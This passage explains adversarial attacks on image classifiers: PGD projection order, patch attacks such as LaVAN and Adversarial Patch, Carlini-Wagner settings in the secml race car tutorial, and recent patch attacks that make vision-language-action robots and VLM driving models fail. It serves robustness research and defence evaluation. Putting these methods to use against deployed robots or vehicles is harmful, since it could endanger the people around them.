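| Iteration 2: box | (0.212, 0.10) | 0.23 | −0.04 |

The first step stays within the budget, but it would raise the second pixel to 1.1, so the box projection resets it to 1. The second step exceeds the budget, so the ball projection multiplies both entries of the perturbation by 0.3 / 0.424, or 0.707, and the box projection again resets the second pixel to 1. The margin loss is now just below zero, so the attack has succeeded.

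With an L∞ budget of 0.25 and sign steps of 0.15, the first step gives the perturbation (0.15, 0.15), which the box projection reduces to (0.15, 0.10). The second step gives (0.30, 0.25). The ball projection reduces this to (0.25, 0.25), and the box projection then reduces it to (0.25, 0.10), where the margin loss is −0.15. Both pixels are now as bright as the limits allow, so further iterations cannot improve the result.

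### Staying within both limits

The box projection comes last in these examples, and it can't push the image back out of the ball. The clean image is itself valid, so clipping a pixel value to [0, 1] either leaves it alone or moves it closer to its clean value. No entry of δ grows in absolute value, so the L2 and L∞ norms of δ can't grow either. Liang and colleagues prove this for L2 and show that the reverse order is also safe. In that order, shrinking the perturbation moves a valid image straight towards the clean one, and every image on that line is valid.

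The result satisfies both limits, but it may not be the nearest image that does. For L∞ it always is, because the two limits combine into one interval for each pixel value:

max(−ε, −x⁰ᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − x⁰ᵢ)

Clipping to this interval gives the nearest point, and doing it in two stages gives the same answer in either order.

For L2, applying the ball projection and then the box projection can leave part of the budget unused, as the second iteration in the table shows. The ball projection shrank the first pixel's change to allow a change of 0.212 in the second pixel, but the box projection then removed half of that. The resulting perturbation has an L2 size of only 0.23. The point nearest to (0.30, 0.30) that satisfies both limits is (0.283, 0.10), which uses the whole budget and has a margin loss of −0.25 instead of −0.04. With more iterations at this step size, the loss stalls at about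 −0.11. Shorter steps overshoot the limits by less, and with η = 0.005 the loss reaches about −0.23.

Liang and colleagues found that projecting onto the box first and the ball second usually comes much closer to the nearest point. In the example, this order gives (0.285, 0.095). *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) gives an exact formula, which divides every entry of δ by 1 + λ and then clips the result to the valid range. The program has to find the λ that gives the clipped perturbation an L2 size of exactly ε. In the example, λ is about 0.06.

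The error matters most for attacks that limit the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. Croce and Hein point out that a typical L1 budget is 12, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, so the perturbation reaches the pixel limits more often. They tested several L1 attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, and almost all became stronger with the exact projection. The approximate projection prevents an attack from reaching some of the images that the budget allows, so the network looks more robust than it is.

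### Two algorithms called PGD

Most papers that mention PGD mean the version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They did not present it as a new method, and call it the standard one for large constrained optimisation problems. Their attack is untargeted and raises the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y:

x ← P(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

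PGD starts from a random point in the L∞ ball and runs for a fixed number of steps. A targeted attack computes the loss for the target class and subtracts each step instead of adding it. Mądry and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient because this makes the step size α easier to set. Each step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by exactly α, which also explains why the perturbations tend to look flat. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so a value that starts at its clean level and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after 30 steps.

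The secml version derives from the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, which Melis and colleagues extended to more than two classes. The secml version minimises the margin loss and steps along the plain gradient. *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd* (Biggio and Demontis) contains the solver, and *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_ls* (Biggio, Demontis and Melis) contains the loss and the starting points.

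| | Mądry and colleagues | secml |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
| Step | Sign of the gradient times α | Gradient times η |
| Budget | L∞ | L1 or L2 |
| Start | Random point in the ball | Clean image |
| Stop | After a fixed number of steps | When the loss is flat, or after 200 steps by default |
| Output | Last image | Image with the lowest loss |

In the secml version, each step has length η‖g‖₂, which depends on the network as well as on η. In the two-pixel example, the gradient has length 5 and each step has length 0.25. If the logits were 100 times as large, as defensive distillation can make them, each step would have length 25 and land far outside the ball. If they were 100 times smaller, each step would have length 0.0025 and the image would barely move. Sign steps would be identical in all three cases.

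The stopping rule also depends on the scale of the gradient. The solver stops if the loss changes by less than a tolerance from one iteration to the next, or if the average loss over the last five iterations is within that tolerance of the average over the five before. While the image is well inside the limits, a plain gradient step lowers the loss by roughly η‖g‖₂². The default values are 0.001 for η and 0.0001 for the tolerance, so the attack stops wherever the gradient's norm is below about 0.32, whether or not the network assigns the image to the target class. Anyone using secml therefore has to choose η to suit the network.

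Biggio and Demontis have the solver return the best image it has found, which helps because a step that is too long can raise the loss. According to Cinà and colleagues, many other implementations return only the last image. By default, the secml attack also looks for a second starting point. It takes the training image with the lowest attack loss, projects it onto the ball around the clean image, and runs the solver again from there if the projected image beats the first result. The documentation gives L2 as the default distance and 1 as the default budget, but the code sets them to L1 and 0, so an attack run with the default budget returns the clean image.

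In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) show that a sign step is a gradient step with each entry of the gradient divided by its own absolute value. Adam's first step is almost the same, but Adam then averages over earlier gradients. Tao and colleagues note that PGD may fail to converge even on simple convex problems because it uses only the current gradient. Suppose the best change for one pixel is 0.03 and α is 0.02. Starting from zero, the change goes to 0.02, then 0.04, then back to 0.02, and keeps alternating. If the whole image returns to an earlier state, every later step is a repeat. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the behaviour of fixed steps to end runs early without weakening the attack. This can save a lot of computation, since strong PGD attacks may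 need a limit of thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately.

Neither version follows all the practices that worked best in *AttackBench*. Nearly all the top attacks there normalised the gradient in some way, and none of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size. Mądry and colleagues normalise the gradient but keep the step size α fixed. The secml version also keeps its step size, η, fixed and doesn't normalise the gradient. *AttackBench* did not test secml.

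The loss may matter even more than the steps. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 95.9 for L2 and 97.0 for L∞ in one library, but only 36.2 and 39.1 in the original code. The main difference that Cinà and colleagues report is that the original code used cross-entropy, while the library used a ratio of two logit differences, which cancels the logits' scale. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that PGD improves when it alternates between losses.

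Two PGD implementations can give different results even with matching settings. The tutorial for secml-torch, which now follows Mądry and colleagues and makes the random start optional, runs targeted PGD on five CIFAR-10 images with "dog" as the target. Two implementations succeed on all five images and a third on only one. Five images are too few to rank the implementations, but the difference shows that "used PGD" is an incomplete description of an attack.

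### PGD as a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack, meaning that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find perturbations with a much higher loss than PGD finds. Their main evidence is that runs from many random starting points ended at similar losses. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other gradient-based attack with the same budget, which is why they use PGD to generate the attacked images for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which fits the conjecture well. Later results are less favourable. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that many seemingly reliable defences did much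 worse against AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of several attacks. Liang and colleagues add that a network trained against PGD with one distance measure may resist only the kinds of perturbation used in training. The conjecture is more plausible for a well-tuned PGD and a single type of budget than for any one setting of the attack. PGD is still a common choice for adversarial training, and Durgule uses 20 steps of it both to train networks and to test them.

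## PGD restricted to a patch: a few pixels, changed without limit

PGD-patch confines PGD to one region of the image, which in the race car demonstration is the car's licence plate. Pixels there can take any value from 0 to 1, so people can usually see the change.

### How a box constraint freezes pixels

Melis and colleagues built this option into their attack on the iCub robot. Their box constraint gives every pixel value its own lower bound l and upper bound u:

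lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every entry i

In an ordinary attack, every lower bound is 0 and every upper bound is 1. To make a patch, the attacker keeps these bounds inside the region and sets both bounds to the clean value everywhere else:

- inside the region, lᵢ = 0 and uᵢ = 1;
- outside the region, lᵢ = uᵢ = x⁰ᵢ.

The projection clips each value to its bounds. Outside the patch, the bounds allow only the clean value, so the projection undoes any change the gradient step made there.

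Many papers on patches use a mask instead. The mask m is a list with the same shape as the image, with 1 for every entry inside the region and 0 for every entry outside. If δ is the perturbation after a gradient step, the two methods compute

box: x ← min(u, max(l, x⁰ + δ))

mask: x ← min(1, max(0, x⁰ + m ⊙ δ))

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Inside the region, both formulas clip x⁰ᵢ + δᵢ to [0, 1]. Outside it, the box gives x⁰ᵢ because both bounds equal x⁰ᵢ. The mask also gives x⁰ᵢ, because it sets the change to zero and the clean value is already valid. The two methods therefore always produce the same image. For example, suppose four pixels all have the value 0.5, the patch covers the first two, and the step gives δ = (0.7, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1). Both methods return (1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5).

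A program can also multiply the gradient by the mask before it takes the step. With plain gradient steps or sign steps this makes no difference either, since the pixels outside the patch start each iteration at their clean values. Masking first does matter if the program divides the gradient by its L2 length. Suppose the patch contains 2% of the pixel values and all the slopes have the same magnitude. The patch's part of the gradient then has √0.02, or about 14%, of the total length. If the program divides by the total length, the steps inside the patch are about one-seventh as long as if it divides by the length of the patch's part alone.

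Another common way to write a patched image is

x = (1 − m) ⊙ x⁰ + m ⊙ z

where z holds the new contents of the patch. This is the same image as before, with δ = m ⊙ (z − x⁰). It shows that the original pixels under the patch don't restrict the result, although they may serve as the starting point for the search.

The L2 size of such a change can be very large. Each colour value can move by up to 0.5 if it starts at mid-grey, and by up to 1 if it starts at black or white. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels has 5,292 colour values, so the largest possible L2 size is between 36 and 73, depending on the patch's original colours. By comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes had an average L2 size of 0.96 for random targets on Inception v3, although that attack could change the whole image.

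### When an L2 budget is also active

An attacker may also limit the L2 size of the patch's perturbation, for example to make it less visible. The order of the two projections then matters. If the ball projection comes first, it shrinks the whole perturbation, including changes outside the patch. The box projection then discards those outside changes, leaving part of the L2 budget unused.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin loss is 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and each plain gradient step adds 0.15 to the first pixel and 0.20 to the second. Now suppose only the first pixel belongs to the patch and the L2 budget is 0.35.

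| Iteration | δ₁, ball then box | Margin loss | δ₁, gradient masked first | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.13 | 0.300 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.04 | 0.350 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.03 | 0.350 | −0.05 |

In the third iteration of the unmasked version, the step gives the perturbation (0.441, 0.20), which has an L2 size of 0.484. The ball projection multiplies both entries by 0.722, and the box projection then resets the second one. This leaves the first pixel with a change of 0.319, when it could have changed by the full 0.35. From then on, each step adds 0.15 and the ball projection removes almost the same amount. The attack stalls at a margin loss of about 0.03 and fails, although the budget is large enough for success. A solver that stops when the loss is flat would also stop here.

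With the gradient masked first, the second pixel never moves, so the ball projection measures only the change inside the patch.

The share of the budget left unused depends on the step length. Suppose again that the patch holds 2% of the pixel values and that all slopes are constant and equal in magnitude. If each full gradient step is ten times as long as the budget, the unmasked version stalls after using 16% of the budget. It uses about 60% if the step and the budget are equal, and over 99% if the step is a tenth as long as the budget. Short steps almost remove the problem, but a user who sees an attack fail may not realise that the step size caused it.

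Projecting onto the box first and the ball second also works, and the result stays within both limits, as in ordinary PGD. Melis and colleagues write their algorithm with a single projection onto the set of images that meet both limits. This avoids the problem, but a program that uses two separate projections instead may not.

### A simulated sticker for the iCub robot

Melis and colleagues wanted to restrict the attack to certain pixels because a real attacker often controls only one object in the scene. For example, an attacker can put a sticker on a bottle but can't adjust every pixel of the background. Melis and colleagues mention a similar idea in earlier work, which used patterned glasses to fool face recognition.

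Their example is a photograph of a laundry detergent bottle, which they altered until the iCub vision system classified it as a cup. One version of the attack could change every pixel, while the other could change only the label, to simulate a sticker. For both versions they show the image from the smallest L2 budget that worked, so this early patch attack did limit how much the pixels changed.

The noise was barely visible when all pixels could change, but easier to spot when confined to the label. A linear approximation suggests why. The smallest L2 change that lowers the loss by M has length M / ‖g‖₂, where g contains only the slopes of the pixels that may change. If only 2% of the pixels may change and their slopes are typical, the change has to be about seven times as long as when all of them may. It is also spread over a fiftieth of the values, so each value changes about 50 times as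 much. Real losses are not linear over such large changes, so the true factor could be quite different.

Melis and colleagues did not make a physical sticker. They cite evidence from other researchers that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, which makes a working sticker plausible. But they optimised their patch for one photograph, and a robot would see the bottle from many angles and in different light.

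### Patches for one image and one position

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) tested such patches on Inception v3. Each patch measured 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and was near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack needed fewer pixels on the same network, about 410, but those pixels could be anywhere in the image.

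Their attack raises the target class's logit and lowers the source class's, which is close to minimising the margin loss. The printed algorithm has the sign of this step reversed, so their code was presumably different. The attack stops when the target class's confidence reaches a chosen level, here 90%, or after 10,000 iterations.

Karmon and colleagues tried two ranges for the patch values. In the "image domain" they clip the values to [0, 1] after each step, as PGD-patch does. In the "network domain" the values can be any number, including ones that no image file or printed sticker could reproduce. For patches made for a single image and position, they report results only for the network domain. Across roughly 100 combinations of image, target class and corner, 79% of the patches made the classifier predict the target with at least 90% confidence. The target was the top class in 91% of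 cases, and 98% of the patches produced some wrong label.

Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel was enough for the network to return to the original class with high confidence. Moving a patch to another photograph also failed, unless a border of the original image came with it. PGD-patch has the same weakness in principle, because it also computes every gradient for one image with the patch in one place. This is a serious problem for an attacker using a physical sticker, but not for one who edits the image file.

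### Averaging over positions and views

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already developed a patch that works in many images and positions. They define an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l. They then look for the patch with the highest average log-confidence in the target class:

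maximise over p: E[ log Pr(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The method is a variant of "expectation over transformation", which Athalye and colleagues had introduced for 3D-printed adversarial objects.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program estimates its gradient from K random draws:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₚ log Pr(target | A(p, xₖ, lₖ, tₖ))

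The attack moves the patch a small step along g and makes new draws for the next iteration. This favours changes that help in most situations. Suppose brightening one patch pixel has a slope of 2 in one position and −1.9 in another, while a second pixel has slopes of 0.5 and 0.4. An attack on the first position alone would mainly change the first pixel. After averaging, the slopes are 0.05 and 0.45, so the attack mainly changes the second pixel.

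In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16 labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of their patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch on five ImageNet networks together, including VGG16. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose network they had not used in the optimisation, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

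This flexibility requires large patches. According to Karmon and colleagues, Brown's patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of tests, even when the attacker had full access to the network. Patches disguised as something else had to cover about 35%.

Karmon and colleagues made a movable version of their 2% patch by choosing a random image and location at every iteration. They trained patches for 14 target classes on 100 images, then pasted the patches into the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

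| Result on new images | Any patch values | Patch values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target class has at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class has the highest confidence | 89% | 74.1% |
| Source class no longer has the highest confidence | 100% | 78.9% |

Keeping the patch valid therefore makes the attack noticeably weaker. Success also depended on the target class. On photographs of bananas, valid patches succeeded 98% of the time when the target was "baseball" but only 6% when it was "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive local texture are easier to imitate in a small square than classes that depend on overall shape, but they tested too few classes to settle this.

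*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches based on Brown's method, so that researchers can test a network without optimising new ones.

Brown and colleagues think their patches work because a classifier must assign one label to each image and learns to pick the most salient object. A patch can be more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues question this explanation. They took patched images and used the gradient to alter pixels anywhere in the image until the network predicted the source class again. Many of the changes were outside the patch, and in some images the patch hardly changed. This could be a problem for defences that use attribution methods to find patches. But the test identifies the pixels that most easily restore the original label, and these need not be the pixels that caused the misclassification.

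### Patches against recent models

Small patches still fool widely used classifiers, though their success can depend heavily on position. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate realistic-looking patches for a chosen target. On ResNet-50, patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, produced the target label in 4.98% of cases at random positions and 97.75% at the point rated most important by Grad-CAM, a method for mapping the regions that support a class. They call their attack black-box, but their training backpropagates a loss that contains the attacked network's confidence, which would normally require access to that network's gradients.

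Defences have also improved. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes copies of the image, each with a different part covered, so that several copies completely hide any possible patch, and then compares the network's predictions. For 75.5% of ImageNet photographs, it can certify that the label is correct and that no patch covering 2% of the image can change it, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, an earlier defence. Without a defence, the network labels 84.8% of clean images correctly. The guarantee holds for any patch contents, including anything PGD-patch could produce, but it assumes a single rectangular patch of known size.

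Attackers can also use more than one patch. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) tested four defended networks on patches made with the LaVAN method. Accuracy ranged from 30.2% to 53.2% with one patch covering 1% of the image, and from 18.3% to 46.3% with four such patches. Accuracy on clean images was also lower in the four-patch test, so the extra patches may not explain the whole drop.

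Much of the newer work is about robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks two of these models, π0 and π0.5. Its method is essentially PGD-patch with the gradient masked first, so that it is computed only for the patch. The attack takes 500 sign steps of 0.01 and clips the values to [0, 1]. It is untargeted and only tries to make the robot fail. The patch stays at one place in the wrist camera's view, but each step uses images from a pool of 696, so the same patch works in many scenes.

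On π0, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels made the robot fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. The robot typically closed its gripper long before it reached the object. Attacking π0.5 required a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which caused failure in 99.3% of tasks, compared with 6.5% for a random patch. Limited changes sometimes sufficed. In one test, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when no value in the patch could move more than 0.1 from its starting point, but at most 8.2% of the time when the limit was 0.05.

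Patches made for one of these models worked poorly on the other. A 64-by-64-pixel patch made for π0 caused 8.9% of π0.5's tasks to fail, and one made for π0.5 caused 24.7% of π0's tasks to fail.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has no access to the robot's model. The attacker instead optimises the patch on the public vision-language model from which the robot's model was built. The patch covers 5% of the image at a random position, and each update averages the gradient over eight random views. The patch reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a robot model, from 68.75% to 33.2%. A patch of random noise reduced it to 48.98%, so covering part of the view accounts for more than half of the fall.

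The same attack reduced π0.5's success rate only from 96.6% to 93.6%. Pang and colleagues give two reasons: training changed this model a lot from its public ancestor, and the model generates movements in repeated steps that smooth out disturbances. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Tae and Lee, who defeated the same model almost completely using its own gradients. The attacker's lack of access to the model probably matters more.

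Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on simulated billboards and bus shelters. Three driving models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of video frames, compared with a baseline of 3.8% to 6.3%. The attacker was assumed to have no access to gradients, so instead of PGD, the attack estimated gradients from about 6,000 queries per patch, averaging over small shifts and changes in lighting. Fernandez and colleagues, like Tae and Lee, worked entirely in simulation, and Pang and colleagues added only static photographs, so the success rates in these studies may not hold for printed patches and moving machines.

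## One race car turned into a tiger by all three attacks

Melis and colleagues designed the race car experiment to demonstrate that the secml software can run attacks from CleverHans, a library built on the TensorFlow framework, against networks written in a different framework, PyTorch. The Carlini-Wagner attack came from CleverHans, while PGD and PGD-patch came from secml itself. The published code gives every setting, so readers can work out what each attack did, but one photograph isn't enough to tell which attack is best.

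### The photograph and the settings

SecML's tutorial code resizes a stock photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. ResNet-18 expects normalised colours, so the classifier subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation of about 0.23. The attacks work on the pixel values before this step, which lie between 0 and 1, and the perturbation sizes below refer to those values. After normalisation, the same perturbations would be about 4.4 times as large.

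| Setting | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | PGD-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that may change | 50,176 | 50,176 | 1,400 |
| Iterations | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Control on L2 size | Penalty, c = 0.4 | Budget of 1.875 | Nominal budget of 5,000 |
| Margin parameter κ | 10⁶ | None | None |
| Search for c | One step, so c stays at 0.4 | None | None |

Melis and colleagues adjusted the step sizes so that each attack converged within 50 iterations. The three step sizes are not comparable, because the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.005 is roughly how far Adam moves each variable w in one iteration, while the other two attacks multiply the raw gradient by the step size.

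The Carlini-Wagner attack produced a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.875, which Melis and colleagues used as the budget for PGD. Both PGD attacks start only from the clean photograph, because the tutorial turns off secml's second starting point.

The code lets PGD-patch change only the pixels in rows 140 to 159 and columns 10 to 79, a rectangle 20 pixels high and 70 wide that contains the licence plate. The rectangle is near the left edge of the picture, slightly below the middle.

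The network labels all three resulting images "tiger". For PGD-patch, Melis and colleagues also show an integrated gradients map, in which the most relevant pixels lie around the plate.

The tutorial also shows the perturbation as an image, which is easy to misread. It subtracts the adversarial image from the clean one, which reverses the sign of δ, so bright areas are those the attack darkened. It then rescales the result to fill the range from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of one grey level can look as strong as one of a hundred.

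### How large the changes are

An L2 size of 1.875 spread over 150,528 values gives a root mean square change of

1.875 / √150,528 = 1.875 / 388 = 0.0048

or about 1.2 grey levels out of 255. Some values change by more and others by less, but few people would notice a change of this size in a photograph.

The change is still large enough that saving the picture would probably not undo it. Rounding to whole grey levels introduces an error of about 0.29 levels per value, roughly a quarter of the average change, and this error is unlikely to push the image back towards its original label. Melis and colleagues did not test this, because their tutorial classifies the image without rounding it.

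The licence plate covers 1,400 pixels, or 2.8% of the picture, and those pixels have 4,200 colour values. Each value can change by at most 1, so the L2 size of the patch's perturbation can't exceed √4,200, or 64.8. If every value started at mid-grey, the limit would be 32.4.

The perturbation therefore cannot come close to the nominal budget of 5,000. Even turning an entirely black picture white would be a change of only 388. In principle, the budget could still matter during a step, because the code applies the ball projection before the box projection, when the gradient step has also changed pixels outside the plate. But at a step size of 0.8, the gradient would need a length of around 6,000 for that to happen. Such a high budget effectively switches off the ball projection, which also avoids wasting budget, as can happen when a patch attack uses both projections.

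The linear approximation used for the iCub sticker also gives a rough estimate of how much the plate has to change. To lower the loss as much as PGD does, the patch's perturbation needs an L2 size of about 11, roughly 6 times that of PGD's. Each value on the plate would then change by about 44 grey levels on average, which is easy to see. The actual change could be quite different, partly because the attack doesn't stop when it matches PGD.

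### What a margin parameter of one million does

The Carlini-Wagner attack normally stops pushing once the target's logit leads by κ. With κ = 10⁶, tiger's logit would have to lead every other logit by a million. Logits in a network like ResNet-18 are typically in the tens at most, so the floor never takes effect. Apart from a constant, the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + 0.4 · margin loss

throughout the run. It keeps raising tiger's logit relative to the leading rival's long after the label has changed, until the growing distance penalty balances the gain.

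Without a floor on the margin loss, the trade-off constant c directly sets the size of the perturbation, and the attack no longer searches for the smallest change that works. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the margin loss is 3 − 3r at distance r. With κ = 0, every c above 2/3 gives r = 1, the boundary between the classes. Without a floor, the minimum is at r = 1.5c, so a c of 0.4 gives r = 0.6, before the label changes, and a c of 2 gives r = 3.

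The perturbation is fairly large for this attack. It changes each value in the race car image by 0.0048 on average, about 2.6 times the 0.0019 for random targets on Inception v3. This comparison is rough because the networks and photographs differ, but a larger perturbation is expected, since Melis and colleagues chose this κ to get high-confidence misclassifications.

CleverHans' *attacks module*, the library's documentation, gives default values that suit a search for small perturbations much better.

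| Setting | CleverHans default | Race car experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Margin parameter κ | 0 | 10⁶ |
| Initial c | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Search steps for c | 5 | 1 |
| Iterations per search step | 1,000 | 50 |
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Early stopping | On | Off |

According to the documentation, running few iterations requires a larger step size and produces larger perturbations. Melis and colleagues cut the iterations to a twentieth of the default but used the default step size. Short runs with a fixed c are not unusual, though. The documented defaults in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, another attack library, are 50 steps, c = 1 and κ = 0.

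Early stopping would probably have ended the attack almost as soon as it began, if CleverHans uses the same rule as Carlini (2016). Carlini's program, *l2_attack.py*, checks progress after every tenth of the run and stops unless the objective has fallen by at least 0.01%. It writes the second term of the objective as c times the larger of zero and the margin loss plus κ. This form has the same gradient as the one with a floor at −κ, but here it adds 0.4 × 10⁶ = 400,000 to the objective. The objective would then have to fall by about 40 between checks. For that, the margin loss would have to fall by about 100 within five iterations, which is implausible.

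### How the program counts successes and which image it returns

Carlini's program subtracts κ, here 1,000,000, from the target's logit before it tests for success. Suppose tiger's logit is 20 and every other logit is below 15. The network labels the image "tiger", but the program compares −999,980 with the other logits and records a failure. Every iteration fails this way, so the program never saves a best image. Carlini's original code would then return a blank array, which represents a uniformly grey picture.

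The CleverHans version returns the starting image instead. In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.cleverhans.c_attack_evasion_cleverhans*, Demontis and Pintor handle this with a wrapper that connects CleverHans to secml and stores every image the network evaluates during the attack. If CleverHans returns an image practically identical to the clean one, the wrapper returns the last stored image. A comment in the code gives the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack as an example of an attack that needs this.

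The "tiger" image from the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore the last image on the path, although the attack would usually return the successful image with the smallest perturbation. This last image should be the one after 49 updates, since the network never evaluates the result of the fiftieth. This makes almost no difference if the attack has converged.

An earlier wrapper by Demontis, in *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_cleverhans*, does not store the attack's path and returns whatever CleverHans returns. With κ = 10⁶, it would return the clean photograph, and the user would conclude that the attack had failed.

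The false failures are also why the search for c has only one step. Carlini's program multiplies c by 10 after each failure until a run succeeds. With five search steps, the false failures would raise c from 0.4 to 4, 40, 400 and finally 4,000, and the wrapper would return the last image from the final run. The distance penalty would have little effect at c = 4,000, so the perturbation could be much larger than 1.875.

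### Why the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD become almost the same

Biggio and colleagues use the margin loss L for secml's PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same loss with a floor. Without that floor, the two attacks differ only in how they limit the size of δ.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x⁰ + δ). At a minimum inside the pixel bounds, the gradient of this sum is zero:

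2δ + c∇L = 0, so δ = −(c/2)∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient at the adversarial image rather than the clean one. The perturbation points in the direction that lowers the margin loss fastest, and its length is c/2 times the length of the gradient.

PGD minimises L subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. If its solution uses the whole budget, a small move along the surface of the ball can't lower the loss any further. The downhill direction must therefore point straight out of the ball:

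δ = −ε∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

This is also a multiple of −∇L. The two conditions become identical when ε equals (c/2)‖∇L‖₂, the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation. Melis and colleagues set ε to this length, so PGD could stop at any point where the Carlini-Wagner attack has fully converged.

The two-pixel example with margin loss 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ illustrates this. The gradient is (−3, −4), so if both pixels are far from their bounds and c = 0.1, the Carlini-Wagner solution is 0.05 × (3, 4) = (0.15, 0.20), with an L2 size of 0.25. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 takes the vector of that length in the same direction, so it produces the same perturbation and the same margin loss of −0.25.

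If the Carlini-Wagner attack finds the best possible solution δ* of its problem, then δ* is also the best perturbation that PGD could find within a budget of ‖δ*‖₂. If another perturbation were no longer than δ* but had a lower margin loss, its sum of squared length and weighted loss would also be lower, so δ* would not have been the best solution.

Carlini-Wagner cannot always reproduce a PGD result. Suppose the margin loss is 3 − 5r², which falls faster and faster with distance r. PGD with a budget of 1 goes to r = 1. The Carlini-Wagner objective is r² + c(3 − 5r²), which is lowest at r = 0 if c is below 0.2 and falls without limit as r grows if c is above 0.2. No value of c makes the attack settle at r = 1. It is therefore more reliable to match the two attacks by running Carlini-Wagner first and PGD second, as Melis and colleagues did.

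The condition can also be used to estimate the length of the gradient in the race car experiment. If the Carlini-Wagner attack fully converged and the pixel bounds had little effect, the gradient at its final image should have a length of 2 × 1.875 / 0.4, or about 9.4. Anyone who runs the tutorial can check this by computing the gradient there. The perturbation should point in the opposite direction and be 0.2 times as long.

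### Where the two attacks still differ

The pixel bounds would not matter if both attacks solved their problems exactly, because the same argument works when they choose only among valid images. In practice, the Carlini-Wagner attack's change of variables keeps pure white and pure black pixels almost unchanged in a run of only 50 iterations, whereas PGD can change them in the first iteration. PGD projects onto the ball and then the box, which can leave part of the budget unused. With changes averaging 1.2 grey levels, the unused part should be small unless large parts of the picture are nearly black or white.

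The attacks also take very different paths. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, Adam's first update changes mid-grey values by 0.0025, regardless of slope. If the whole picture were mid-grey, this update would have an L2 size of 0.0025 × 388, or 0.97, already half the final size. Most of the remaining iterations then probably redistribute the change, as the penalty shrinks changes to values with shallow slopes and the loss enlarges changes to values with steep slopes.

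PGD starts with much smaller steps and changes each value in proportion to its slope. With a gradient of length 9.4, each step is 0.094 long, and the image takes about 20 steps to reach the edge of the ball. After that, the projection cancels the outward part of each step, and the image moves along the surface.

The same estimate shows why PGD-patch needs a step size 80 times as large. If slopes on the plate are typical, the plate's part of the gradient is about 1.6 long. At a step size of 0.01, nearly 50 steps would change the plate by only about 0.75, which would lower the margin loss by little more than 1. At 0.8, each step changes the plate by about 1.25, and the total change could reach about 60 if every step pointed the same way and no pixel reached a bound.

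A network's loss has many points that satisfy the stopping conditions, so two paths can end at different ones. Melis and colleagues do not report how closely the two perturbations match. The equal sizes and shared label are consistent with the argument above, but Melis and colleagues set the sizes to be equal.

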